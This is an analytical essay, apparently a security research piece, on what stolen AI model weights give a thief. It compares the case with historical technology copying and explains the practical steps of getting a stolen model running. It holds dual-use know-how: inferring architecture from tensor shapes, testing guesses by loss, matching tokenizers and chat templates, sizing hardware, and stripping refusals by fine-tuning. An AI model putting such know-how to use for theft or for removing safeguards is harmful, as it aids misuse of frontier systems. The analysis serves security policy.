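# Tacit Knowledge and the Value of Stolen AI Model Weights

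## What does a stolen weight file contain, and what does it leave out?

Model weights are the numbers that a neural network learns in training and that determine what it does afterwards. A large language model, the type of AI behind today's chatbots and coding agents, often has a trillion or more of them. They are stored in ordinary computer files that anyone with access can copy. Some developers publish these files for download, and models released this way are called open-weight models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their strongest models secret. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American policy research organisation RAND, describes weights as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core capabilities. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, treats them as the end product of a developer's entire investment and warns that an adversary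 who stole them could erase years of technological advantage.

The file leaves out the code, machines, data and experience that produced it. How much a thief would need them depends on how the model works and what the thief plans to do with it.

### How a model comes about and how it runs

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that might come next, p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ), where θ stands for all the weights. Most of the calculation is multiplication and addition. The program turns each token into a list of numbers, then multiplies the list by large tables of weights, repeating this step through dozens of layers. The architecture is the plan of the calculation: the number of layers, the size of the tables, and the order of the operations.

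Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict a very large amount of text, code and other data. For each stretch of T tokens, the training software computes a loss, L(θ) = −(1/T) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ), where θ stands for the model's weights. The loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the tokens that came next. The software calculates which way to move each weight to lower the loss, moves them all a small step that way, and repeats the process a great many times with new batches of data. A finished weight file holds only the final value of θ. The data, step sizes and failed trial runs all helped shape that value, but nobody can fully recover them from the file.

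In post-training, the next stage, developers fine-tune the model on examples of the behaviour they want. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the software strengthens whatever earned a high score. The results of both go into the weights, so a thief who copies the finished model gets them too. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in the second *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, that improvements in capability come increasingly from techniques that developers apply after the initial training. These include letting a model use more computing power on intermediate steps before it answers. A model's trained ability to reason at length is in the weights, but the software that sets how much computing power it can use, gives it tools and checks its work is not.

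Many of the limits on what a model will do are in the weights, as *AI Security Priorities* points out, so a thief gets them with the file. The systems that monitor users run on the developer's servers and are not stolen with it. Sella Nevo, one of the researchers behind RAND's study of weight security, argued that neither safeguard would restrain a thief for long, since the monitoring no longer applies and further fine-tuning can remove the trained refusals (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*).

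Running a trained model to get outputs is called inference. The weights of a very large model do not fit on one chip. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, several times the memory of a single AI chip. The inference stack, the software that loads the model and serves requests, must therefore split the weights across multiple chips and coordinate them. Pretraining a frontier model takes weeks or months on a very large cluster, a group of chips connected to work on one job. Running a single copy of the model needs only a small fraction of those chips.

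### What a laboratory has

A laboratory's assets fall into four groups, and a thief who copies nothing but the weights obtains one of them.

| Group | What belongs to it | Does a thief of weights alone get it? |
|---|---|---|
| The weight file | The final values of all the weights, with the effects of pretraining and post-training | Yes |
| Other files | The configuration (a short description of the architecture), the tokenizer (which turns text into tokens and back), inference code, training code, training data, internal documents | No |
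| Physical resources | Chips, the network that connects them, buildings, power and cooling | No |
| What the staff know | Experience of what works and what fails, skill in diagnosing faults, judgement about what to try next | No |

The other files differ greatly in size and use. The configuration and tokenizer are very small and matter mainly for running the model. Training code matters for making the next model. A laboratory's own training pipeline may run to tens of thousands of lines, according to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a second RAND report that extends the work on weights to the techniques behind them. The training data may be larger than the model. Nevo mentioned a rumour that the data for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, came to more than ten terabytes.

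All of these are still files, and an intruder who can reach the weights may well take some of them too. For example, when OpenAI's own AI agents broke into the model-sharing company Hugging Face in 2026, they downloaded four private code repositories and gained access to credentials, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Stealing the weights alone is therefore the worst case for the thief, and a convenient starting point for analysis, because each further item can be added to it. A thief can't download chips or power stations, but may already own suitable machines or be able to rent them.

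Staff knowledge is the hardest of the four groups to define. It is tacit, meaning that people have it but no document contains it. Some of it is simply what nobody has written down, such as an engineer's memory that a certain setting ruined a training run. The engineer could record that in an afternoon, and an intruder could then copy it like any other file. Other tacit knowledge can't be fully put into words, such as the judgement an experienced researcher uses when deciding to stop a half-finished run. To get that, a thief would have to hire the researcher or develop similar judgement through practice.

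Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use a wider term, algorithmic insights, for the techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. They count three kinds:

- insights for pretraining, such as new architectures and better ways of cleaning data;
- insights for post-training, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's answers steer its further training;
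- insights for inference, such as quantisation, which stores weights at lower precision so that the model runs more cheaply.

An algorithmic insight need not be tacit. The same training recipe can exist as code, as an internal document and in the heads of the people who devised it, and it can leak from any of the three. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues concede in a note that access to a model's weights can also reveal some of the innovations that went into it. For instance, the sizes of the tables of weights in the file reveal much about the architecture. So the "No" in the last row of the table is a little too strict.

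### Using a model and building the next one

Running a model means loading its weights onto chips and getting outputs from it. Developing it further means producing a more capable successor, which the thief might do by continuing to train the stolen weights or by training new ones with the stolen model's help. Light fine-tuning is a borderline case because it changes some of the weights, but it counts as running if it only removes refusals or fits the model to a narrow job, since the result is not a successor.

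The main contrast in RAND's 2026 report is between stolen weights and stolen insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that a thief who holds a frontier model's weight file has a ready-to-use capability, and can run the model, fine-tune it and profit from it without doing any research and development of their own. A stolen insight cannot be run, and its value lies in what the holder can make with it over several generations of models, on the holder's own machines. The report therefore ranks certain insights above any single model, and describes insights as "the capacity to build frontier AI, not merely to use a particular instance". Its example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. A rival who had learned the method before its publication would have had no new model to deploy, but could have made every language model it trained from then on much more usable.

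Between 2012 and 2023, according to the report, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance in language models about every eight months, a nearly threefold gain each year. At that rate, a builder whose methods were two years out of date would need roughly eight or nine times as much computing power as a competitor to reach the same result.

But according to the report, an insight is worth little to someone without the computing power, data and engineers to apply it, so the value of stolen insights varies more from thief to thief than the value of stolen weights does.

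This is a sensible first way to sort the problem, but the study argues for it without testing it. The study draws on a workshop and follow-up interviews with twenty experts, a literature search and a scoring of security measures. Its aim was to work out how a laboratory could protect its insights, and it expressly does not estimate the loss from the theft of any particular insight. Nobody in the study tried to run a weight file without the developer's help. Both halves of the contrast may also be overstated. A weight file is immediately useful only to someone who has the chips, the software and the missing details of the architecture, so the condition the report attaches to insights also applies to weights to some degree. And the weights may be worth more to a builder than the contrast suggests, if they are a good starting point for further training or if the thief can use the model to learn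 what the laboratory's staff know.

The argument that stolen weights are ready to use rests largely on cost. In the 2024 interview, Nevo cited estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and compared these with a running cost of usually less than half a cent per 1,000 tokens. At half a cent, $78 million would pay for 15.6 trillion tokens. Nevo acknowledged that a thief might need to know the exact architecture, which the weights do not always reveal, and would need some understanding of machine learning, but called these "fairly small potatoes" compared with producing the weights. That comparison may be right, but these requirements could still prevent a small criminal group from using the weights. The half-cent figure also applies only to someone who already has working machines and software.

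These figures are for models that have long been surpassed. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give later figures for the Chinese developer DeepSeek that better show what theft saves. DeepSeek reported a computing cost of $5.6 million for the final training run of its V3 model, and said this excluded earlier research and trial runs. Outside analysts put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million, about ninety times as much. The two sums are not strictly comparable, because the hardware also serves other models and remains usable after the run. DeepSeek published V3's weights, but if it had not, a thief who took them would have avoided both the final run and the search for a training recipe that preceded it. The thief would still have lacked the hardware needed to search for the next recipe.

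### The public record

Bengio and colleagues report that no theft of a frontier developer's weights had been publicly confirmed and documented by December 2025. None appears to have become public in the year since.

The closest case to a stolen weight file in 2026 happened at Fireworks AI, an American company that runs models for more than 10,000 business customers. In early October an intruder used the company's internal credentials to get into customer accounts. According to 林's Taiwanese news report *警惕AI資安風險* (2026), the company first told customers it had found no sign of access to their models or datasets. On November 9 it corrected this, saying the breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited set of accounts, as quoted in Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). A second intrusion, on October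 24, reached the company's development machines through an outside cloud provider.

The intruders took unfinished material belonging to a hosting company's customers, and the coverage names no frontier laboratory among them. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, describes a financially motivated group and a wider pattern of attacks known as LLMJacking, in which criminals seize a company's paid access to language models and resell it. Google's investigators saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day. Such criminals don't need the weights, because stolen access lets them use a model along with someone else's cluster, inference stack and engineers.

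The most prominent official accusation of 2026 concerns distillation rather than the theft of weights. In a joint advisory that September, three American security agencies (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) accused DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and three other Chinese firms of extracting billions of tokens from American models through millions of requests. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. It reproduces some of the original's behaviour without its weights, but a company can do it only if it already has a model to train, a cluster to train it on and people who know how, which a thief of weights may not have.

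The absence of publicly known thefts is weak evidence that none has taken place, because victims may not notice a theft or may keep quiet about it. In the SolarWinds affair, which Nevo recounted in the interview, a group that investigators linked to Russian foreign intelligence had about fourteen months of undetected access to more than 200 organisations, including Microsoft and the Pentagon, and how much it copied is still not fully known. There is also no known case of a thief trying to use a frontier model, so evidence on how using a model differs from building one has to come from situations that are only partly similar.

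## What have earlier technologies shown about copying without know-how?

Engineers have tried to copy lasers, atomic bombs and aircraft without help from the people who made them, and historians and sociologists have studied how well they succeeded. Much of this research builds on the idea of tacit knowledge, which Michael Polanyi, an émigré chemist, developed in Britain in the mid-twentieth century. He summed it up as "we can know more than we can tell". Dennis (2013) explains in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* that Polanyi had a political purpose. Nazi Germany and Stalin's Soviet Union had attacked the freedom of science, and he feared that Britain might do the same. If research depended on knowledge that only practising researchers had, no state could possess that knowledge or manage science without them. A foreign intelligence service would face the same difficulty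 in copying another country's technology.

### Learning to build a laser

In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins studied tacit knowledge by tracing how physicists learned to build the TEA laser, which produces a powerful beam from carbon dioxide at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory first ran one in 1968 but kept it secret until 1970. In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to. He interviewed scientists at all seven, and later at the five North American laboratories involved in bringing the technique to Britain. The equipment cost only £500 to £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simplest version could make another in a few days.

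Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with access to unpublished internal reports, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had all been in contact with one that had a working laser, through visits, phone calls or transfers of staff. In two cases, scientists told Collins they had tried and failed to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the device. Another group built what looked to them like an exact copy of a working laser. It didn't work, they couldn't find out why, and they gave up.

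One reason was that the experts themselves did not know which details mattered. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and left the impression that they needed very precise machining. A group that tried to machine them that precisely failed, and lost perhaps six months and £2,000. Meanwhile, another British laboratory had built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and an American one had built a working laser with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

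The study doesn't cleanly separate tacit knowledge from secrecy. The laboratories were competing, and some scientists admitted that they answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. Information was also deliberately left out of early articles on the laser. Collins conceded that a new experimental device was probably an unusually good case for the argument. But copying can remain difficult for a long time. Western laboratories took about twenty years to repeat Russian measurements of a property of sapphire, and Collins (2000), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, attributed the delay partly to missing tacit knowledge.

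In Collins's laser study, a British laboratory that had failed to build the laser bought a finished one from a manufacturer, so it no longer needed to know how to build one. Collins mentions this only in passing, but it may be the study's most relevant detail for stolen weights. The laboratory may still have needed some skill to keep the laser running, since one scientist said that the big lasers in most laboratories worked perhaps one day in five.

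### Stolen plans for an atomic bomb

In a 1995 article that later became a chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that designing nuclear weapons depends on tacit knowledge, which people gain through experience and can't write down. They argued that this knowledge could be lost. If nobody designed or tested a nuclear weapon for two generations, they wrote, people who wanted one would have to reinvent it, even if they had all the old diagrams.

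Their first piece of evidence was the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, where the United States designed the first atomic bombs. By early 1943 physicists understood the principle well enough to teach it in five lectures. The first plan for the laboratory, from late 1942, called for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later the technical staff was about 3,000, mainly because practical tasks that had looked simple turned out to be hard.

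MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories, many of whom described judgement that comes only with experience. Dennis adds that American laboratories need about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a weapons designer. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledged that their interviewees had an interest in stressing the need for experience, because some were using the same argument to oppose a ban on nuclear testing.

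The Soviet bomb is a better test, because the Soviet Union had the plans. Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist who had worked on the core of the plutonium bomb at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed diagram and description of the bomb. In that design, a shell of explosives squeezes a ball of plutonium until a nuclear chain reaction starts. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, received the material in the second half of 1945. His team had already begun its own design but decided a copy would be safer.

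The Soviet team learned from the documents which design worked. The documents and an official American history published in 1945 made the team confident enough to pursue fewer approaches at once than the Americans had. For example, a team with Fuchs's description could skip work on a plutonium bomb that fired one piece of metal into another. Los Alamos had abandoned that design in July 1944 after finding that the chain reaction would start too early.

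The Soviet bomb project could skip much less of the practical work. Khariton later said that the stolen information did not substantially reduce the number of experiments, and that his scientists had to repeat all the American calculations. Some of that repetition may have been checking, since a spy's report could contain mistakes. But chemical engineers still had to learn to cast large, uniform blocks of explosive, and electrical engineers had to make the charges go off at the same moment. Khariton at first asked for 70 people, and officials wanted to know why he needed so many, but he eventually needed many times that number. The finished bomb had only minor differences from the American one.

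The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, four years after receiving the plans, which was slightly longer than the original American project took. But it also had to build an atomic industry to make the plutonium, so the four years overstate the delay caused by missing know-how. Progress was also slow in Britain, which had sent more than twenty scientists, including Fuchs, to Los Alamos and still needed five years to build its bomb after starting work in 1947. British engineers never found a way to stop the explosive blocks from shrinking unevenly as they set, so they filled the gaps with PVC tape.

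MacKenzie and Spinardi reported that every foreign programme they examined seems to have succeeded with its first test, which counts against the strong version of their argument. Dennis drew a more moderate conclusion, that a lack of tacit knowledge rarely stops a weapons programme but makes it slower, more expensive and more likely to fail early on. The evidence fits this conclusion better than the idea that such a lack is a barrier.

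The clearest failures came from Livermore, California, where the United States opened a second weapons laboratory in 1952. Staff with security clearance could read everything that Los Alamos had written down. Livermore's first two tests, in 1953, fizzled, and the first was so weak that the tower holding the bomb was still standing afterwards. Its designers had chosen a new type of core instead of copying an existing design. Full access to a successful programme's documents did not give them the experience to improve on its designs.

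Someone who steals weights starts much further along than Khariton did, because a weight file is the finished product of training, while Fuchs's papers described a bomb that the Soviet Union still had to build. MacKenzie and Spinardi themselves used a computer program as an example of something far easier to copy than to create. A weight file also stays the same in storage, whereas radioactive decay and corrosion change a bomb, so someone has to judge whether the changes matter and make replacement parts.

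### Fighter aircraft

Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, extended the argument to theft on a much larger scale. They argue that a country copying a weapon needs absorptive capacity, meaning the laboratories, factories, skilled workers and earlier experience that allow it to use what it obtains. It also needs the original maker's know-how, which is increasingly tacit and spread over whole organisations. About fifty engineers designed the American F-117 stealth aircraft, but more than 6,000 worked on the later F-35, so a single defector from the F-35 project could pass on only a small part of its know-how.

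Gilli and Gilli compared two attempts at imitation. Before the First World War, Germany matched the British battleship *Dreadnought* within three to five years, although its shipbuilders had much less experience. China had far more foreign material when it tried to match the F-22, the leading American stealth fighter. Between 2007 and 2011, Chinese hackers took about fifty terabytes of data from Pentagon servers, including designs of stealth fighters. China also obtained the wreck of an F-117 that came down in Serbia in 1999. Its own stealth fighter, the J-20, entered service in 2017, about twenty years after work began, and they judged it clearly inferior to the F-22.

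The engines were the weakest point. China spent about $22 billion developing engines for combat aircraft between 2010 and 2015, and one of the engines exploded in a ground test in 2015. At an air show in November 2018, three of the four J-20s on display flew with Russian engines. China could therefore use Russian engines before it could build reliable replacements.

In Gady's 2019 interview *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way to Military-Technological Superiority*, Mauro Gilli gave several reasons why stolen designs had helped so little. The designs may be out of date, leave out technical details, contain instructions that make no sense to an outsider, or fail to explain how the parts fit together. In a modern fighter, a very small mistake in any of these can be catastrophic.

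Even the original maker can lose the ability to build something. The United States stopped producing the F-22 in 2011, and a study begun six years later found that restarting would cost about $10 billion. Some of that money would presumably go to factories and suppliers rather than to recovering know-how. Fogbank, a material used in American nuclear warheads, is a clearer example of lost know-how. Most of the people who had made it in the 1980s had left, and they had kept few records. Reproducing it took ten years and more than $90 million.

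The evidence on China comes partly from anonymous sources and outsiders' assessments of a secret aircraft, and it ends in early 2019. It shows that theft did not close the gap in twenty years, but not how long the gap lasted after that. MITRE's *Arming the Eagle, Outpacing the Dragon* (2022), an American study of Chinese weapons development, quoted the Defense Department's view that China was at or near the frontier in many advanced technologies. It still listed the difficulty of copying such technologies as one limit on China's strategy.

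### Can an AI model explain the missing steps?

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley made a similar argument about state bioweapons programmes in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014). In her view, besides materials and written procedures, a programme needed experienced staff and an organisation in which they could work together and pass on their skills.

In the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) reject the assumption that tacit knowledge protects against biological weapons. They argue that AI developers' safety assessments underestimate the danger because they rely on this assumption. According to a University of Virginia commentary, *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), the core of their argument is that so-called tacit knowledge can be broken down into separate capabilities, and that an AI model may be able to put the guidance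 for each into words. Brent and McKelvey's main example is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian terrorist, who had no scientific training but built a bomb with information from the internet. His notes describe choosing between methods and dealing with repeated problems, skills that supposedly require an apprenticeship.

In at least one earlier case, the missing know-how was easy to put into words. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) describes Iranian engineers whose uranium-enrichment centrifuges kept breaking apart for no obvious reason. Technicians had been assembling the parts with bare hands, and traces of sweat were enough to unbalance a machine that turned at least 60,000 times a minute. The engineers took some time to discover this and lost a number of centrifuges along the way. Anyone who knew that the technicians needed gloves could have told them, and a well-informed AI model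 might have suggested it.

The laser electrodes are harder for Brent and McKelvey to explain. The scientists with a working laser did not know that a banister rail would work, so they could not have told anyone, and no document contained the answer for a model to learn from. A model could still have suggested rougher shapes to try and helped to interpret the results, which would have shortened the trial and error but not removed it.

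Breivik's case has the same limit. It is a single success, in chemistry rather than biology, and he too had to learn from his failures. It shows that a determined person can acquire practical skill without a teacher, which Dennis would not dispute. It does not show how often such people fail or how much time a model would save them. The argument may be stronger for AI development than for biology, because a model can carry out many of the steps of AI development on a computer as well as explain them.

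### A captured bomber

In all these cases except the purchased laser and the Russian engines, the copiers had a description and had to make the object themselves. A thief of weights is more like an air force that has captured a working aircraft. The Soviet Union got working aircraft this way in 1944, when three American B-29 bombers made emergency landings near Vladivostok and a fourth crashed. The B-29 was the most advanced bomber of its time and had cost about $3 billion to develop, more than the atomic bomb. The United States had ignored a Soviet request for 120 of them.

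According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber* (2009), the Soviet air force was systematically testing the three intact B-29s by January 1945, about six months after the first one landed. One flew for almost a decade. Soviet pilots could fly a B-29 without Boeing's help at a time when their country could not have built one, because they already knew how to fly and the aircraft came with its engines and instruments.

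In June 1945 Stalin ordered the designer Andrei Tupolev to copy the B-29 bomber exactly, within two years. Workers took one aircraft apart and kept a second as a reference. According to CBS News' *'Piece By Piece'* (2001), a report on research by the Smithsonian Institution, the project involved 900 factories and research institutes, which measured and photographed about 105,000 parts and produced 40,000 detailed drawings. The copy, the Tu-4, first flew in May 1947.

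Even with a B-29 in front of them, Soviet engineers could not reproduce it exactly. Soviet mills rolled aluminium in metric thicknesses, so the engineers had to work out for each part whether a slightly thicker or thinner sheet would be strong enough. They kept the aircraft within one per cent of its planned weight. The remote-controlled gun system needed parts that Soviet industry had never made. They used a Soviet engine design, which was possible only because Soviet factories had built American Wright engines under licence for years. The finished copy, the Tu-4, had some of the B-29's faults, including engine fires. The Soviet Union eventually built about 850 Tu-4s.

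The F-117 wreck shows that having the object does not always help this much. China had the wreck of an American stealth aircraft from 1999, but Gilli and Gilli still found features on the J-20 that made it easy to detect. A wreck can't be flown, and copying its shape and materials takes skills that flying a working aircraft would not.

| Case | Is the copy exact? | Does using it take the maker's skill? | Does making the next version take it? |
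|---|---|---|---|
| TEA laser | No. One apparently exact copy failed. | To some extent. Many large lasers ran unreliably. | Yes. Even the inventors improved it by trial and error. |
| Soviet atomic bomb | Very close, after four years' work | Not to set it off, but experts must judge how stored weapons age. | Probably. Livermore's new designs failed at first. |
| Bioweapons | No. Each group has to repeat the practical work. | Disputed, since models may be able to guide users | Disputed for the same reason |
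| J-20 fighter | No. It resembles the F-22 but performs worse. | Not for bought parts. It flew with Russian engines. | Yes, on the evidence up to 2019 |
| Tu-4 bomber | Nearly, with Soviet engines and guns | No. Soviet crews flew the captured originals. | In part, and Soviet industry learned much of it by copying. |
| Weight file | Yes, down to the last digit | Some skill is necessary, but perhaps not the maker's. | Probably, at least in part |

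The captured B-29s are a closer match for stolen weights than Fuchs's diagram is, because they could be used before anyone understood how to make them. Weights are easier to copy, however, than the bombers were for Tupolev. The Soviet Union had three working bombers and needed hundreds, and each additional one took the labour of thousands of people. A thief can make as many perfect copies of a file as storage allows. The difficulty of making a physical object to the right standard caused most of the delay for the laser builders, the bomb makers and the Chinese engine designers, and it does not arise for the weights themselves.

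The thief is worse off in another respect, because a weight file is not a complete machine. The B-29s needed fuel, a runway and trained pilots, all of which the Soviet air force had. A thief who took only the weights still needs chips, an inference stack and the missing details of the architecture. This matters less if finished products already supply much of the skill. Dennis describes how this happened with PCR, a method of copying DNA. At first each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" to make it work, but manufacturers later built the skill into a machine that any laboratory could buy.

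The comparison is weakest for building a successor. Tupolev's engineers could remove an instrument, see what it did and ask a factory to make another. A thief can't work back from the weights to the training in the same way. The Soviet Union also learned a great deal by copying. Thousands of workers acquired new skills, and Air & Space Forces Magazine credits the project with modernizing the whole Soviet aircraft industry, from the design offices to the smallest suppliers. That experience was useful for the bombers that followed the Tu-4. Copying a weight file takes no such effort, and the thief learns nothing about training a model from doing it. The thief may learn something from getting the model to run, but mostly about inference.

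## What must a thief do to make a stolen model work?

A thief who has only the weights must find, adapt or write a program to run them. For published models, other people have usually done this work already. Two inference engines that are free to download, vLLM and SGLang, run many of the largest open-weight models. For a model with a secret architecture, the thief would first have to work out how the weights fit together. The best evidence on how hard that is comes from engineers who had trouble running models they were allowed to use.

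### Identifying the tensors

A weight file is a list of tensors, the tables of numbers the model multiplies by. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong titled *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture*, someone asked whether a thief could rebuild an unreleased frontier model from the weights alone. One person replied that the file gives at least the size of every tensor and probably a useful name for each, and that some files also contain details of the architecture. An engineer can use this information to work out the number of layers and their width.

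If the tensors' names are missing or unfamiliar, the thief has to guess what each tensor does from its size and its place in the file. The names don't affect the calculation. According to Mistral AI's *Model Card for Mixtral-8x7B*, the Hugging Face version of that model has different parameter names and a different file format from the original release.

Mistakes at this step are usually obvious. The program stops if asked to multiply tables whose sizes don't match, and swapping two important tables of the same size should turn the output into nonsense. Software can also read the numbers in the right table in the wrong order. vLLM's *Kimi K3* is a guide to running an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion weights that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. It warns that on some AMD chips, two settings for the layout of the weights can conflict and corrupt the output.

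### Reconstructing the architecture

The tensors don't show everything that happens between the multiplications. Models apply an activation function there, a simple formula that changes each number in a list and usually has no weights of its own. The tensors also don't show every setting. Kimi K3 is a mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel sub-networks. Its tensors would show that it has 896 experts, but not that each token uses only 16.

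The same LessWrong reply suggested trying each standard activation function and keeping the one with the best benchmark results. This would be quick if the model used a common function in every layer. But the reply's author doubted that brute force could recover a whole architecture, because a frontier model has too many tensors. Another participant guessed that the job would take between "many person-months and millions of person-years", depending on how many new ideas the architecture contained, and that most of that time would go into reinventing the algorithms.

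The two ends of this range are roughly a million times apart, and the participant gave no calculation for either. The upper end is hard to believe, because a laboratory with 5,000 employees would need 200 years to put in one million person-years, and real laboratories designed their models in far less time. A thief can also test each guess on a finished set of weights, which the designers did not have. The thief can run ordinary text through the model and measure the loss, which should drop sharply once the model's calculation is right. This works best when only one detail is missing. If several are wrong at once, correcting one may barely change the loss, so the number of new ideas probably matters as much as the participant thought.

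Kimi K3 has several unusual features that a thief would have to reproduce. In a conventional model, the attention mechanism, which relates each token to earlier ones, keeps a record of every token so far. In 69 of K3's 93 layers, the model instead keeps a summary of fixed size, which it updates with every new token. K3 also has an unusual activation function and a new way for layers to use the output of earlier ones. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that none of the SGLang engine's existing routines for mixtures of experts worked on K3 without changes. SGLang's engineers had Moonshot's help. Someone with only the tensors would see that some had unusual shapes, but would still have to work out the rule for updating the summary.

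The participant who gave the wide estimate also called the scenario unrealistic, because the thieves could probably steal important parts of the code too. Someone who replied later agreed, and added that working out the architecture would then not be too hard. The objection is strong because a computer that runs the model needs both the weights and the code. The person who asked the question concluded that "steal the weights" must be shorthand for stealing the other necessary parts as well.

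### Errors that do not stop the program

Even a thief with the code and a description of the model could get details wrong. The LessWrong participant gave the example of Gemma, a model Google released in early 2024 with a technical report and working code. In *Fixing All Gemma Bugs* (2024), the brothers Daniel and Michael Han listed eight problems they had found in about a week. Some were in the report or Google's own software, and others were in popular programs for running the model.

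One problem was the activation function. Gemma needs an approximate version of a formula called GELU, but some programs used the exact version. *Low Level Technicals of LLMs* (Han, 2024) explains that the correct version is the one the developer used in training, even if another is mathematically more accurate. Rounding causes similar problems. At one point Gemma multiplies by the square root of 3,072 (about 55.43), which Google's code rounds to 55.5 in the model's 16-bit number format. Another program used that format for token positions, so positions 8,190 and 8,191 both became 8,192 and the model could not tell them apart.

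None of these mistakes produced an error message. The brothers began looking for them because the loss was wrong, and they could compare the programs with Google's code.

Mistral AI, a French developer, unintentionally tested what happens without such code when, on December 8, 2023, it posted a link to an 87-gigabyte file containing its new model Mixtral, with no explanation. A full description followed three days later, according to Willison's *Mixtral of experts*. In the meantime, people rushed to work out how to evaluate the model before official inference code existed, according to Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research. They had some success. *MixtralKit*, an unofficial program for running the model, reported a score of 71.3 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 69.7 for Meta's larger Llama 2 70B.

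Another group, DiscoResearch, published a working version of Mixtral, then changed one of its formulas to match equations in earlier papers on mixtures of experts. Benchmark scores rose by a few per cent, but a user reported in the discussion on DiscoResearch's *mixtral-7b-8expert* that the model now failed a riddle it had solved the day before and wrote worse code. A member of the group replied that the change did not match the original implementation, and undid it. The user had only a handful of personal test questions, too few to show how much worse the model had become, but the report suggests that a thief who chose between formulas by benchmark score alone, as the LessWrong reply proposed, could choose the wrong one.

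### Matching the tokenizer and the prompt format

The model handles each token as a number. The size of one tensor shows how many tokens there are, but not which piece of text each number stands for. A thief might be able to work this out as people break a substitution cipher, but stealing the tokenizer would be much easier. A completely wrong tokenizer produces gibberish, but smaller mistakes are harder to notice. Microsoft released its Phi-4 model with a faulty tokenizer definition, and Willison recalls in *Phi-4 Bug Fixes by Unsloth* that he saw strange markers at the end of the model's answers without knowing why.

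A chat model also needs prompts in the same format as the conversations it learned from in post-training, where special markers show where each turn begins and ends. A program called the chat template has to add these markers to every new prompt. The weights don't show this format. The Hans tested Gemma with the opening of a knock-knock joke. Gemma correctly replied "Gemma who?" when the prompt began with the right marker, but repeated "Knock knock" when that marker was missing.

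vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* measured how much damage a wrong format can do. An engineer ran Kimi K2, an earlier Moonshot model, on vLLM and gave it 4,000 requests. Many of them required a tool call, a message in a fixed format that asks another program to do something, such as search the web. Moonshot's own service made 1,286 valid tool calls on this test. The copy on vLLM made 218.

The weights were the same, and the engineer traced the failures to three faults in the handling of text:

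- vLLM silently dropped a setting that adds the marker for the start of the model's turn, so the model often continued the user's message instead of answering it.
- When an earlier message was empty, the template inserted stray brackets and quotation marks into the prompt.
- The model sometimes labelled its tool calls in a slightly different style from the one vLLM could read, and vLLM then threw the whole call away.

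After Moonshot corrected its template, the number of valid calls rose to 1,007, but 318 still failed, partly because the model tried to use tools that the request had not offered. Moonshot's service prevents this with a separate program called the Enforcer, which blocks any token that would name an unavailable tool. Someone who stole K2's weights would not have the Enforcer and might conclude that the model was less reliable than it is.

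*How to build a day-0 API for Kimi K3*, by Baseten, an American company that hosts models, argues that most quality problems come from this kind of text handling. Many people blame quantisation instead.

### Handling the number format and fitting the model into memory

The file normally records the number format of each tensor, and a thief could also infer it from the tensor's size in bytes. The thief would still have to find out which format to use for the intermediate calculations. If a result is too large for the format, it becomes infinity and the model's output is useless. Unsloth, the Han brothers' company, found this problem with Google's later model Gemma 3 on older Nvidia chips whose fastest circuits support only one kind of 16-bit arithmetic. A thief with older chips than the developer's could run into the same problem.

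The number format also determines how much memory the model needs. The weights alone take up N × b ÷ 8 bytes, where N is the number of weights and b is the number of bits for each. For a model with a trillion weights and chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, this gives:

| Bits per weight | Size of the weights | 80 GB chips needed | Eight-chip servers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 TB | 25 | 4 |
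| 8 | 1 TB | 13 | 2 |
| 4 | 500 GB | 7 | 1 |

At 8 bits per parameter, the weights take up 1,000 gigabytes, so the thief needs 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. These chips usually come in servers of eight, so in practice the thief needs two servers. At 4 bits, the weights take up 500 gigabytes and fit on one server, which has 640.

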